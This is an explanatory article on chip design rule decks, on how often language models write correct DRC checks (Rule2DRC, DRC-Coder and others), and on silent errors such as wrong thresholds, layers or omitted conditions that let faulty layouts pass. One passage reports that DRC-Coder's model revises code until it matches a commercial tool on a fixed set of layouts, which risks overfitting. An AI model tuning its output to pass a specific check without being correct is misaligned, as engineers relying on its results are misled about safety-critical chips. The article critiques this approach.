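# Over-reliance on AI-generated chip rule decks and other safety-critical engineering files, and how to verify them before use

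## What is a rule deck, and why does an error in one matter?

A rule deck is a program that checks the drawing of a computer chip against the requirements of the foundry, the factory that will make the chip. The drawing, called a layout, consists of shapes, mostly rectangles, on dozens of layers. Most layers correspond to one step of manufacture, such as laying down metal or opening a hole. The foundry can reproduce the shapes only within certain limits, called design rules. For example, wires that are too close together may fuse, and a wire that is too thin may break. Foundries publish their rules both in a design rule manual for people to read and as a rule deck (called a runset in older documents) for a computer to run. Running the deck on a layout is called design rule checking, or DRC.

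Engineers have long written decks by hand, which is slow. *Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes translating rule text into a working script as a bottleneck that recurs with every new manufacturing process. Several research groups have therefore tried giving the job to language models, and Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 rules to measure how often the models get it right. An error in a script can go unnoticed, because a deck that is missing a rule still runs and can return the same empty list of violations for a faulty layout as for a good one.

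### One rule, from the manual to sign-off

Most foundries keep their rules confidential, but IHP, a German research institute that also manufactures chips, publishes a full 75-page manual, *SG13G2 Open Source Layout Rules* (2024), for a process whose narrowest features measure 0.13 micrometres (µm). Rule M1.b requires a gap of at least 0.18 µm between shapes on Metal1, the lowest layer of wiring. The rule also covers notches, which are gaps between two arms of the same shape, like the space inside a letter U.

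To turn this into a script, an engineer looks up Metal1 in the manual's layer table, finds that it has the number 8 and the subtype 0, and writes something like the following, in the language of the free layout program KLayout:

```
metal1 = input(8, 0)
metal1.space(0.18).output("M1.b", "Metal1 space or notch below 0.18 um")
```

The first line fetches the Metal1 shapes. The second finds every gap below 0.18 µm and writes it to a report under the rule's name. A checking engine carries out these instructions. KLayout contains one, and the big commercial engines are Siemens's Calibre and Synopsys's IC Validator. Larger decks follow the same pattern. In an open deck for a GlobalFoundries 180-nanometre process, hosted at foss-eda-tools, the programmers put the text of each rule in a comment above its code. However, the code for minimum Metal1 width skips the cores of memory blocks, an exception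 missing from the comment above it.

Suppose two wires lie 0.17 µm apart. The engine writes one entry under M1.b to a results file. When the engineer opens that file on top of the layout, a marker shows where the violation is, as IHP's *Usage* page illustrates. The engineer moves one wire 0.01 µm farther away and runs the deck again. Sign-off, the last round of required checks before the layout goes to the foundry, normally requires an empty DRC report. Foundries sometimes accept a listed exception, called a waiver, but KLayout's *Design Rule Checks (DRC) Basics* warns that they usually reject layouts with violations, partly because a bad layout can contaminate the production line.

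Spacing is one of four common kinds of rule. IHP's values for Metal1 illustrate them all:

| Kind | What it limits | IHP's value | A layout that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width | How thin a shape may be | At least 0.16 µm | A wire 0.15 µm wide |
| Spacing | The gap between shapes on a layer | At least 0.18 µm | Two wires 0.17 µm apart |
| Enclosure | How far one layer must extend past a shape on another | At least 0.01 µm of metal around a via, a vertical connection 0.19 µm wide | A via in the middle of a wire 0.20 µm wide, which leaves 0.005 µm on each side |
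| Density | The share of the chip's area that a layer covers | 35% to 60% | A chip of 1 mm² with 0.28 mm² of Metal1 |

The density rule can require a designer to add metal that carries no signal, because etching and polishing act unevenly on a surface with large bare patches. In the example, the designer has to add at least 0.07 mm² of this filler.

Many rules also have conditions. If one of two Metal1 wires is wider than 0.3 µm and they run side by side for more than 1.0 µm, the gap between them must be at least 0.22 µm. If the width and the side-by-side length both exceed 10 µm, the gap must be at least 0.60 µm. A gap of 0.20 µm is therefore legal between some wires and a violation between others, and a deck that contains only the two lines above does not report the violation.

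### How many rules there are, and who writes them

The number of rules in a deck depends on what one counts. IHP's *Precheck (Minimal) DRC rules*, the short list behind the institute's rejection test, has 112 entries. Kim and colleagues put the number for a manufacturable layout in the thousands, as does Siemens for the official decks that foundries supply. But Ferguson, also writing for Siemens, refers to millions of checks in *Design rule checking in today's integrated circuit design environment*, up from a few hundred in the past. According to an older article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, each new generation of a process adds 20% to 30% more checks. Ten generations at that rate would multiply the count by between 6 and 14, turning a few hundred checks into a few thousand. The figure of millions may count individual operations inside the checks, or it may be loose marketing.

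The foundry's engineers write the deck while the process is still in development. According to Electronic Design, they draw test designs, check them with the existing deck, make them in silicon, study the failures and revise the rules, repeating the cycle until enough of the chips work. They use one particular engine throughout, and the finished deck, run on that engine, defines what the foundry will accept from its customers.

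Zelnik (2015), in *Can You Trust a DR-Check Without a DR-Spec?*, reported that programmers wrote the code straight from the manual's rule descriptions, with no formal specification in between. His company sold software to fill that gap, so he had a reason to emphasize it. Still, the manual and the deck are separate texts that people have to keep consistent, and copying errors do happen. IHP's manual requires at least 1.10 µm between filler shapes on the transistor-gate layer and certain wells. IHP's *Main DRC rules*, the web listing of what the deck checks, gives 15 for the same rule. The next row of that list holds a density rule whose value is 15 percent, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. The deck may well contain the right number.

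### False alarms and missed violations

If a deck enforced a 15 µm gap where the manual requires 1.10 µm, it would raise false alarms on correct layouts. These waste time, but an engineer sees the marker, measures the gap, finds nothing wrong and reports the problem to whoever maintains the deck. The opposite error is a missed violation, where the layout breaks a rule but the deck shows no marker, so nobody reports the problem.

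A question on KLayout's user forum shows how easily fixing a false alarm can cause a missed error. A user named Laurent had a spacing rule of 1.0 µm and a script that flagged three places, one of them wrongly. Replacing the command `space` with `isolated`, which checks only gaps between separate shapes, removed the false alarm but also a real notch error. Laurent noticed because the drawing happened to contain a notch; without one, the new script would have looked like an improvement.

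This suggests that a deck will tend to grow more lenient if people correct it only in response to complaints. Users report false alarms, which programmers then fix, but they don't report violations that the deck misses.

A missing decimal point can make a check miss every violation. In KLayout's language, a number with a decimal point is in micrometres, while a whole number is in database units, commonly one nanometre each. IHP's list gives the minimum width of the top metal layer as 2, meaning 2 µm. An engineer or language model that copies this number and writes `width(2)` sets the minimum to two nanometres. IHP requires every shape to lie on a 5-nanometre grid, and no shape on that grid can be so thin. The check would run on every layout and never report a violation.

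Other gaps are deliberate. Rule dnwell.6 in the *Periphery Rules* of SkyWater, an American foundry, requires certain radio-frequency transistors to sit inside a protective well. Nobody has coded this rule in an open deck for the same process at foss-eda-tools, according to a comment in the deck's source. Someone who reads only the report the deck produces won't see that comment.

False alarms can also hide real errors. Checking tools often stop listing violations at 1,000 or 10,000 per rule, according to Electronic Design's *How Shift Left Physical Verification Accelerates DRC Convergence*, so a check that raises thousands of false alarms can keep a real violation off the list. Waivers carry a similar risk. KLayout attaches each waiver to a named block of the layout, so the waiver can end up on the wrong block if someone later renames blocks.

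Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. It includes both acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem that the system did not flag. An empty DRC report encourages the second error, though experiments are needed to determine how susceptible engineers are to it.

### Why an error in the checker spreads

When a designer draws two wires too close together, the mistake affects one chip, and the rule deck is meant to catch it. A wrong spacing value in the deck puts every layout checked with it at risk. For a foundry's official deck, that means the layouts of all its customers on that process.

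A spacing limit that is set too low also produces more overly narrow gaps than chance would suggest. Designers want small chips, so they and their layout software pack wires close to the limit and correct whatever the deck reports. If the deck sets the minimum spacing at 0.16 µm but the process needs 0.18 µm, a dense layout could have thousands of gaps of 0.16 or 0.17 µm, and the report would flag none of them.

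An error in a rule deck does more damage if no later check can catch it. In *Design rule checking errors and how Calibre nmDRC helps avoid them*, Ferguson (2025) distinguishes the sign-off run, which applies the full deck and takes hours to days, from quick checks during design, which apply a subset of the rules and finish in minutes. If a design team uses a language model to write a quick spacing check but still runs the foundry's own deck at the end, any violation the quick check misses will surface at sign-off. Ferguson estimates that failing the final check leads to days or weeks of rework, but no faulty chip is made. If the same generated code goes into the sign-off deck, nothing else tests the design before the chip is manufactured. The same is true of code that checks a company's private rules, because no foundry deck repeats them.

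The later check helps only if it is independent. The quick mode that Ferguson describes selects its subset from the sign-off deck. *How to Overcome the Advanced Node Physical Verification Bottleneck* (Gianfagna, 2026) describes an early-stage tool for IC Validator that also uses the foundry's sign-off decks. Using the same deck is convenient and keeps the two runs consistent, but it also means that a wrong value in the deck affects both runs.

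Even a correct deck catches only violations of the rules that someone ran. IHP's checking script has switches that turn off whole groups of rules, including density. IHP rejects a layout for breaking what it calls critical rules, which protect other customers' chips and the cleanroom. Breaking a standard rule typically ruins only the designer's own chip. The 112-rule rejection test omits via enclosure and the wider spacing for wide wires, so a layout can pass it and still produce a chip that doesn't work.

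### From a deck error to physical harm

A bad rule deck usually costs money rather than injuring anyone. According to Zelnik, an inaccurate check wastes chip area in the better case and lowers yield, meaning fewer working chips per wafer, in the worse one. Foundries and chip companies test chips before shipping them, and those tests find most short circuits and broken wires, so the faulty chips are scrapped before they can hurt anyone.

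An error in a rule deck can cause harm by letting through chips that work at first but wear out early. For example, if the deck misses a wire slightly thinner than the rule allows, the wire still conducts and the chip passes its production test. But the same current now flows through less metal, and over years of heat and load it can gradually displace the metal atoms until the wire breaks, a process called electromigration. A chip in a brake controller, an aircraft or an infusion pump would then fail in use, and could cause harm if the system's safeguards, such as a second processor that compares results, didn't catch the failure. This risk is inferred from how chips wear out, not from an accident that investigators have traced to a rule deck.

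Some checks bear on reliability more directly. IHP's rules cap the ratio of metal area to transistor-gate area, because large pieces of metal collect charge during manufacture and can damage the thin insulation under the gate. Its checking script skips these "antenna" rules unless the engineer switches them on. Velivala (2013) reported in *DRC debugging challenges in AMS/custom designs at 20 nm* that layout designers also faced spacing rules that depend on the voltage between two wires. Gianfagna describes separate electrical checks, which ordinary DRC cannot perform, for damage from static discharge, excess voltage and the breakdown of insulating layers. Foundries and design teams also encode these checks in scripts, and omitting one can lead more directly to a failure in the field than omitting a density rule.

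The deck doesn't cover some other hazards. SkyWater's manual marks layout guidelines for electromigration as not checked by DRC, so in that process an engineer has to check for electromigration another way.

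## How often does a language model write a correct rule check?

In Rule2DRC, a benchmark far larger than the ones before it, the best of three language models wrote a correct check for about one rule in three on its first attempt. Kim and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and stronger models have appeared since. Other studies report figures between 63% and 100%, but none of them measures how often a model writes a correct check for an unfamiliar rule. One of these figures is the share of rules that a conventional program can handle.

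### Earlier ways of generating decks

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Design Rule Checking Script Generation via Key Information Extraction*, treated writing a rule check as a word-labeling task. Their system, DRC-SG, uses a small language model called BERT to label the parts of a rule. In the rule "Minimum vertical width of ACT is 48 nm", where ACT is a layer, BERT labels ACT as the object, "vertical width" as the property and "48 nm" as the lower bound. An ordinary program then looks up the checking function for that property and fills in the layer and the number. Every checking engine has its own language, so switching engines requires a new translator but not a new labeling model.

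The training set began with about 130 published rules for a 15-nanometre process, expanded to 2,970 by reordering sentences, paraphrasing them and filling templates with other layers and numbers. On 200 rules for a 7-nanometre process, the model reached an average precision of 85.3% and an average recall of 88.0%. Precision here is the share of labelled words that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of words needing a label that received the right one.

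Zhu and colleagues did not measure the share of scripts that were correct, because scripts for different rules vary so much in structure. That share was probably much lower than either of these numbers. The 200 rules contain 2,101 words that matter, or about ten per rule. If the model had an independent 88% chance of labeling each of these words correctly, it would get all of them right in only about a quarter of the rules. Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, so the real share may be higher.

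The model was also worse at identifying qualifications than numbers. It found 91% of the words that state a lower limit, 84% of those that state a condition, and 70% of those that state a restriction such as "may not bend". Zhu and colleagues expected engineers to correct the scripts by hand. They used the same basic method in a 2023 follow-up, DRC-SG 2.0.

Another approach has a person interpret the English. Krinke, Fischbach and Lienig (2024), in *Layout Verification Using Open-Source Software*, describe Babylon, a generator that contains no language model. An engineer writes each rule in a variant of KLayout's own language, in any order. Babylon works out which layers and operations each rule depends on, sorts them so that every layer exists before a command uses it, and writes a KLayout script. If the programmers improve how Babylon implements one kind of check, the improvement applies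 to every rule of that kind, in every process.

Babylon's deck supports 74% of the more than 1,000 rules for a 180-nanometre process from the foundry X-FAB. This figure measures coverage rather than accuracy, and the other 26%, or at least 260 rules, are absent from the deck. To test accuracy, Krinke and colleagues checked individual operations on test layouts, then added deliberate errors to an example layout known to be clean and ran the whole script on it. The script reported the added errors and nothing else. The researchers don't say how many errors they added, so it is hard to tell how many of the roughly 740 supported rules this last test exercised.

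Babylon has an advantage over a language model, which may omit a rule without any indication. Babylon determines whether KLayout can carry out each operation, so its developers know which rules are missing.

### A perfect score on seven rules

DRC-Coder, a system from 2025, gives both the reading and the programming to language models. Its developers wanted a fast checker for the layouts of standard cells, which are small reusable circuits such as logic gates, on a process below 3 nanometres. It works in four steps:

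1. A "planner" model receives the foundry's description of a rule. This is often a line of terse text plus a drawing that defines the distances, so the planner calls on a second model that can interpret images. The image model can also examine layouts in which a commercial checker has marked violations.
2. The planner turns all this into a written account of the conditions to check.
3. A "programmer" model writes a Python function that takes the shapes in a layout and returns a list of violations.
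4. An evaluation program runs this function on sample layouts and compares the results with the commercial checker's report. If they differ, the programmer model receives the discrepancies and revises the code, and the cycle repeats.

DRC-Coder's developers measured an F1 score of 1.000 on seven rules, compared with 0.631 for plain prompting. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of reported violations that are real and recall *R* is the share of real violations that the code reports. A score of 1.000 means the code raised no false alarms and missed no violations.

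Kim and colleagues point out that DRC-Coder needs access to the evaluation layouts and their correct results, and they warn that this can encourage overfitting. Its perfect score therefore shows that a model can keep revising its code until it agrees with a commercial tool on a particular set of 29 layouts, but not whether the code would agree with the tool on other layouts.

Seven rules are also a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and the code for all of them were truly correct, the failure rate could still be as high as 35% per rule, at the usual 95% confidence level. *AutoDRI* (2026), which presents a later system, calls DRC-Coder's output "commercial-grade", but seven rules are weak evidence for that. The survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) is more careful. It notes that a program can run without covering the whole rule, and proposes counting how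 many variants of a rule a generated checker handles.

DRC-Coder also needs a trusted deck, because the commercial checker can't produce its report without one. Kim and colleagues therefore describe DRC-Coder's main purpose as distilling and speeding up existing checks. That is useful for a layout program that has to check its output constantly, but an engineer writing the first deck for a new process has no finished deck to copy.

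### Why resemblance is a poor measure of correctness

If there is a trusted script for a rule, the easiest way to grade a generated script is to compare its text with the trusted one. Abdelmalak, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *An AST-guided LLM Approach for SVRF Code Synthesis*, did this at Siemens for SVRF, the language of the company's Calibre engine. They collected 400 pairs of rule descriptions and scripts from internal sources and used language models to expand the set to 741. They trained three small models on 593 pairs and kept 74 for the final test.

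Before training, all three models scored 0%. The best of them, CodeT5, reached 57.2% after ordinary training and 62.9% after training that penalized mistakes in the structure of the code, such as a wrong command, more than mistakes in minor options. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 40%" is a relative gain for a weaker model on a different set of rules. CodeT5 has 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Abdelmalak and colleagues list a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among their baselines but give no score for it.

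The researchers graded each script on its command, its options and numbers, and the order of its layers, and the 62.9% is a weighted average of those three grades, not the share of correct scripts. They don't disclose the weights. If the weights were equal, a model that always chose the right command and the right layers but got every limit wrong would score at least 67%, better than CodeT5, without writing a single correct check. A score of 62.9% could also come from a model that got most rules entirely right and the rest entirely wrong. Only running the scripts could distinguish these cases, and the study didn't run them.

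Still, this grading method is better than the standard ones. The same 74 scripts scored 0.840 on BLEU and 0.898 on ROUGE-L, two measures of text overlap originally developed for translations and summaries. These measures can miss errors that change what a script does. In an example from Abdelmalak and colleagues, almost all the text of a generated line matched, but it lacked a pair of parentheses, so a size condition no longer clearly applied to the result of the whole operation. The line would either mean something different or fail to run.

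A rule from Rule2DRC shows the problem in numbers. Certain high-voltage transistor regions must stay at least 0.550 µm away from a kind of well. The first line below is a correct spacing check for this rule, and the other two are variants of it:

```
hv_ndiff.separation(nw, 0.550.um)
hv_ndiff.sep(nw, 0.550.um)
hv_ndiff.separation(nw, 0.055.um)
```

The second line does the same as the first, because `sep` is a shorter name for `separation`. The third has a misplaced decimal point and allows gaps ten times too small. ROUGE-L takes the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, doubles its length and divides by the combined length of the texts. If names and numbers count as words, each line has five, and each variant shares four with the first line. Both variants therefore score 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80, so the score doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from an error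 that would let through unmanufacturable layouts.

A script can also score low even though it does nearly the same job. Kim and colleagues show another script for this rule, which enlarges the transistor regions by 0.550 µm and looks for wells that the enlarged regions reach. It scores only 0.55 by the same count. They present it as fully equivalent, but there seems to be a small difference. The KLayout command it uses, `interacting`, also selects shapes that merely touch, so the script would flag a legal gap of exactly 0.550 µm. If specialists can miss this in a one-line example, comparing scripts by eye is not much safer than comparing them by word count.

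### What happened when researchers ran the scripts

Rule2DRC grades a script by what it does. Kim and colleagues built it from three groups of rules. They took 310 from SkyWater's public manual for its 130-nanometre process, and spent two months writing reference scripts and drawing test layouts for them by hand. Because rules for newer processes tend to be more complicated, they added 490 invented rules that combine several layers and conditions. The last 200 rules, also invented, use KLayout commands that were rare in the first 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the 690 invented rules along with their scripts and layouts. The researchers spent another month reviewing every one, correcting the scripts and discarding the rules they couldn't repair.

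The benchmark has 13,921 layouts, and every rule has some that obey it and some that break it. Many are at or very close to the limit, such as layouts with gaps of 4.999, 5.000 and 5.001 µm for a minimum separation of 5.0 µm. A model taking this test receives only the text of the rule, whereas DRC-Coder also receives layouts.

Kim and colleagues compare each generated script with a reference script on every test layout for the rule. The generated script succeeds if, on each layout, both scripts report a violation or both report none. The success rate is the percentage of rules for which the generated script succeeds.

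Under this standard, a single disagreement on a single layout makes a script a failure, but some incorrect scripts can still pass. It checks only whether a script reports something, so a script that flags the wrong wire on a faulty layout passes. A script that ignores one condition of a rule also passes if none of the layouts tests that condition. This is a bigger concern for the SkyWater rules, which average 5.3 layouts each, than for the invented multi-condition rules, which average 20.7. On balance, the success rates probably overstate how many scripts were correct.

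Kim and colleagues also gave the models KLayout's documentation, because its language is obscure compared with Python. They condensed the documentation into a single text of about 60,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and put it in front of every request. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the success rate of a single attempt by more than 20 percentage points. The model scored 32.5% with the documentation, so it must have scored below 12.5% without it. An engineer who just pastes a rule into a chat window and asks for a KLayout script is working without this help, unless the model already knows the language or can look it up.

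With the documentation, the success rates for a single attempt, averaged over 30 runs, were:

| Model | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% |

Some of the failed scripts crashed, while others ran but gave wrong results. Generating many scripts per rule and choosing among them raises the scores considerably.

These averages depend heavily on the mix of rules. Kim and colleagues broke down the results by group for GPT-OSS-20B:

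| Group of rules | Number of rules | Commands per reference script, on average | Success rate of GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From SkyWater's manual | 310 | 2.6 | 39.2% |
| Invented, with several conditions | 490 | 9.2 | 5.0% |
| Invented, with rare commands | 200 | 5.5 | 11.7% |

So the same model is right about two times in five or one time in twenty, depending on the rule. Most of the difference may come from the length of the script. If the model had a 70% chance of getting each command right, independently of the others, it would succeed on 40% of rules that need 2.6 commands, 14% of those that need 5.5 and 4% of those that need 9.2, which is close to the actual results. This calculation is crude, because it is fitted to three data points and treats every script in a group as if it had the average length. But it would explain why rules with many exceptions are so much harder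 than a plain minimum width, even though each exception is simple.

Even a short rule can need more than one command. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pad, a metal area for connecting the chip to the outside world, must lie inside the fourth metal layer with a margin of at least 0.850 µm. The reference script needs one command to find margins that are too thin and another to find any part of a pad that lies outside that layer.

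Of the three groups, the first best predicts performance on a real deck for an old process like SkyWater's, though 39.2% may be somewhat high. Kim and colleagues dropped rules with ambiguous wording, which someone writing a real deck can't do. SkyWater's manual and open decks were also online for years before these models came out, so some of the answers may have been in their training data. For a process at 7 nanometres or below, Kim and colleagues intend the second group as the better guide, but those rules came from a language model rather than a foundry, so it's uncertain how closely they match real ones.

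### What newer models can probably do

The scores above don't show the best that current models can do, because all three models date from 2025 and Kim and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models. They used one of those, GPT-5.2, to draft rules and scripts and had to correct some of the drafts, but they don't report how many.

More recent work on related tasks suggests that the best models have become much better at chip layout. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes giving a written specification and ordinary design tools to general-purpose coding agents, which are language models that can run software and react to the results. In a day or two of computing, with only a few high-level prompts from people, the agents designed three circuits on SkyWater's process: an analog-to-digital converter, a delta-sigma modulator (a core part of another type of converter) and a phase-locked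 loop, which generates a steady clock signal. All three layouts passed DRC, but only after the agents repeatedly read violation reports and repaired the geometry.

*AutoDRI* describes a task closer to writing a deck. Its agents turn written design rules into constraints for a solver, a program that draws standard cells by searching for an arrangement that satisfies every constraint. With more than ten complex rules in force, nearly all of the 41 test cells passed a DRC run in KLayout.

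Both systems had an existing deck to catch their mistakes, which an agent writing the deck itself would lack. These results show that current models can work with design rules, and they make it likely that the best ones would score considerably higher than 32.5% on Rule2DRC. They don't show how much higher, but the benchmark and its code are public, so a team that plans to use a newer model can measure that model's score.

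Some engineers can't use the best models for this work. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* notes that commercial process files cannot be sent to cloud models, so for a commercial 65-nanometre process it tests open-weight models running locally. The same restriction would apply to any confidential design rule manual. A team in this position is limited to open-weight models, the best of which have also improved since Kim and colleagues ran their tests.

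### From one rule to a whole deck

A high success rate per rule can still produce a faulty deck. If each check is correct with probability *p* and errors occur independently, all *n* checks in a deck are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. For 1,000 rules at 99.9% each, that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one wrong check is about 63%.

One thousand rules is a realistic number. X-FAB's 180-nanometre process has slightly more, and Zhu and colleagues put the count for 7-nanometre processes in the thousands. The table also gives the result for 112 checks, the number in IHP's minimal rejection test.

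| Correct checks per rule | Expected wrong checks in 1,000 | Chance of at least one wrong check in 1,000 | Chance of at least one wrong check in 112 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% | 11% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |

At the 32.5% accuracy that GPT-OSS-120B achieved, about 675 checks in a deck of 1,000 would be wrong. The deck would be obviously unfinished, partly because much of it would crash. Accuracy of 99% to 99.9% is probably more dangerous, because an engineer could review dozens of checks, find them all correct and reasonably conclude that the rest are fine. At 99%, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen checks has a 61% chance of finding no errors, even though the deck contains about ten. To have a 95% chance of getting all 1,000 checks right, a model would need an error rate of no more than about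 one in 19,500 checks.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. A model that makes a mistake about how KLayout treats whole numbers, for example, may repeat it in every rule with a whole-number limit. Suppose that errors always occur in groups of ten related rules, and that the average is still one wrong check per deck. The chance that a deck contains any error then falls from 63% to about 10%, but a deck with an error has at least ten wrong checks. Grouped errors are easier to find, because a reviewer who spots one can search for the rest, but they do more damage if nobody spots any of them.

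All of this concerns uncorrected first drafts, and people make mistakes in first drafts too. Kim and colleagues did not give their 1,000 rules to engineers under the same conditions, so their results don't show whether engineers' first drafts would be better, or by how much.

Existing benchmarks also cannot establish that a model is good enough to write a whole deck unaided. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs on no more than one rule in 1,000, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 rules without a failure. Rule2DRC has 1,000 rules, so even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, or about three wrong checks in a deck of 1,000 rules.

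## Which mistakes in a generated deck go unnoticed?

Mistakes that make a check miss violations without crashing are the most likely to go unnoticed, since crashes and false alarms draw attention. In Rule2DRC, more than a third of GPT-OSS-120B's first attempts that ran gave wrong results, though some of those were false alarms.

### Seven mistakes that let a faulty layout through

The following script, adapted from an open KLayout deck for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, checks two spacing rules for Metal1:

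```
m1 = input(68, 20)
m1.space(0.14).output("m1.2", "Metal1 spacing below 0.14 um")
wide = m1.sized(-1.5).sized(1.5)
wide.separation(m1, 0.28).output("m1.3", "Spacing to wide Metal1 below 0.28 um")
```

The second line flags gaps below 0.14 µm. The third finds wide wires. It shrinks every shape by 1.5 µm on each side, which erases anything up to 3 µm wide, then grows what remains back to its old size. The fourth requires a gap of at least 0.28 µm next to those wires. The script still runs normally with any of the mistakes in the table.

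| Mistake | In the script | A faulty layout that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule left out | The second line is missing | Two narrow wires 0.05 µm apart |
| One condition left out | The last two lines are missing | A gap of 0.20 µm next to a wire 5 µm wide |
| Wrong layer | `input(69, 20)`, which fetches Metal2 | Any two Metal1 wires that are too close |
| Wrong threshold or unit | `space(0.014)` or `space(0.14.nm)` | A gap of 0.10 µm |
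| "Greater than" for "at least" | The third line as it stands, if the rule covers wires at least 3 µm wide | A gap of 0.20 µm next to a wire exactly 3 µm wide |
| Wrong distance measure | `space(0.14, projection)` | Two wires placed diagonally, 0.09 µm apart in each direction, so that their corners are 0.13 µm apart |
| Empty layer | `input(68, 2)`, a number that no shape uses | Any two Metal1 wires that are too close |

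A spacing check that uses `projection` misses diagonally placed wires that are too close together, because it compares only edges that face each other and these wires have none. KLayout's default, straight-line distance, detects these errors.

The wrong-layer mistake is especially hard to notice here because Metal2 has the same 0.14 µm limit. The check would find real violations on Metal2 and list them under a Metal1 heading, so it would seem to work.

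A wrong threshold can let violations through or cause false alarms, but a missing rule or an empty layer never produces an error marker.

KLayout does not treat an empty layer as an error. Such errors would annoy engineers, because many layouts leave some layers unused. A script can test whether a layer is empty, according to KLayout's *DRC Runsets*, but somebody has to write that test. Layers that the script computes can also be empty. If the third line above had `15.0` instead of `1.5`, only metal more than 30 µm wide would remain after the shrinking, and the wide-wire check would have nothing to examine in most layouts.

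### The same mistakes in a deck that people wrote

These errors also occur in the SkyWater deck, which dates from October 2020, before language models could write this kind of code. foss-eda-tools' *Some fixes to sky130A klayout DRC script* shows the deck's code before and after a round of corrections, and several mistakes appear in both versions.

One such mistake is a wrong threshold. The description of the check capm.11 gives a minimum distance of 0.5 µm between a capacitor layer and nearby metal, but the code enforces 0.14 µm. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. If 0.5 µm is correct, a gap of 0.3 µm passes when it should fail.

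Another unnoticed mistake seems to be a wrong layer. A check on how far Metal1 extends past its contacts should first select the contacts with a thin Metal1 margin. The generated code instead looks for places where the transistor-gate layer has a thin margin around Metal1. Few contacts will lie at such places, so the check will rarely flag anything.

A third mistake disables whole groups of checks. The deck has a setting for aluminium or copper wiring, and the copper checks begin with a line like this:

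```
if backend_flow = CU
```

In Ruby, the language underlying KLayout's scripts, one equals sign assigns a value and two compare values. The deck defines `CU` as false, so this line sets `backend_flow` to false and skips the code below it, whatever the user chose. As a result, at least 19 copper checks never run. Some of these lines also misspell the name as `bakend_flow`. Two equals signs would have made the misspelling crash the script, and somebody would have found it, but with one, Ruby creates a new variable and continues. The fault affects only people who switch to copper, because aluminium is the default.

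The corrections introduced a larger gap. The new version switches off every check on the transistor layers and the manufacturing grid, though the description of the corrections mentions mainly spacing rules. This may have been deliberate, or someone may have forgotten to reverse a temporary setting. An engineer who runs the new version unchanged gets a report that covers little besides the wiring. The new version also treats a wire exactly 3 µm wide as wide on Metal3 but not on Metal1, Metal2 or Metal4.

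### A worked example: the pad with no metal under it

Leaving out one condition can be hard to spot even in a script of two lines, such as the one for Kim and colleagues' pad rule, which requires the metal layer M4 to extend at least 0.850 µm past each pad. With both layers already loaded, the script is:

```
pad.enclosed(m4, 0.850.um).output("PAD_M4_ENC", "M4 margin below 0.850 um")
(pad - m4).output("PAD_M4_ENC", "Pad outside M4")
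```

The first line compares the edges of the pad with those of the M4 shape around it. The second subtracts M4 from the pad and flags whatever is left.

The name `enclosed` suggests that the first line covers the whole rule. It does not. According to KLayout's *DRC Reference*, the command reports a margin that is too small, including a margin of zero, but not a place where M4 lies inside the pad. The manual recommends a separate subtraction to find those. For a pad 60 µm square, the two lines give these results:

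| M4 around the pad | First line | Second line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extends 1.000 µm past every side | No violation | No violation |
| Extends 0.849 µm past one side and 1.000 µm past the others | Violation | No violation |
| Ends exactly at one side and extends 1.000 µm past the others | Violation | No violation |
| Stops 5 µm short of one side and extends 1.000 µm past the others | No violation | Violation |
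| Stops 5 µm short of every side | No violation | Violation |
| Absent | No violation | Violation |

If a language model omits the second line, the last three layouts pass, even though they are the worst. The shortened script flags a margin that is one nanometre too small but passes a pad with no M4 under it.

A reviewer could easily miss the fault in the shortened deck. Both lines report under the same name, so the list of checks still contains PAD_M4_ENC. A quick trial with a thin margin also produces a marker in the right place. Only a test layout in which part of the pad lies outside M4 would expose the omission.

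Comparing the layout with the circuit diagram should catch these layouts if the missing metal breaks a connection. But a pad that only partly overlaps M4 may still be connected, so that comparison and the electrical tests on the finished chip could both pass.

Experienced programmers routinely write this pair of lines. In the SkyWater deck, for example, one line measures how far the fourth metal layer extends past the vias above it, and another subtracts that metal from the vias. A model that has learned what `enclosed` means in English, but not which cases the command misses, has no basis for adding the second line.

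### Errors that begin in the manual

A script can follow the manual's wording and still be wrong, because the wording may be unclear or incomplete.

If a manual doesn't say whether a spacing rule applies to notches, a programmer could justify either `space`, which checks them, or `isolated`, which ignores them. The SkyWater deck uses `isolated` for Metal1.

That deck omits some rules because its writers could not interpret them. Comments in the code mark several via rules as "not coded because not understandable" and another as inconsistent with its neighbour, so a careful reader can see what is missing. A language model asked to check an unclear rule will probably pick an interpretation and write a check that looks just like one for a clear rule. Rule2DRC can't measure how often such guesses are right because Kim and colleagues removed the ambiguous rules.

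Some conditions are missing from the manual altogether. *DRC-Coder* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes a spacing rule for M0, the lowest metal layer in a process below 3 nanometres. The foundry describes the rule in a drawing with a few symbols. The rule requires a horizontal gap of more than one grid unit between shapes, depending on their parallel run length, the distance over which two shapes run side by side. This length is negative if the shapes are offset too far to run side by side.

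Chang and colleagues found from a commercial checker's reports that it also flagged metal within one grid unit of the cell's left or right edge, a condition the description does not mention. The condition probably exists because cells sit side by side on a chip, where metal near the edge of one cell could be too close to metal in the next. Even a better language model would need more than the description to solve this problem, either the checker's reports or an engineer who knows the unwritten condition.

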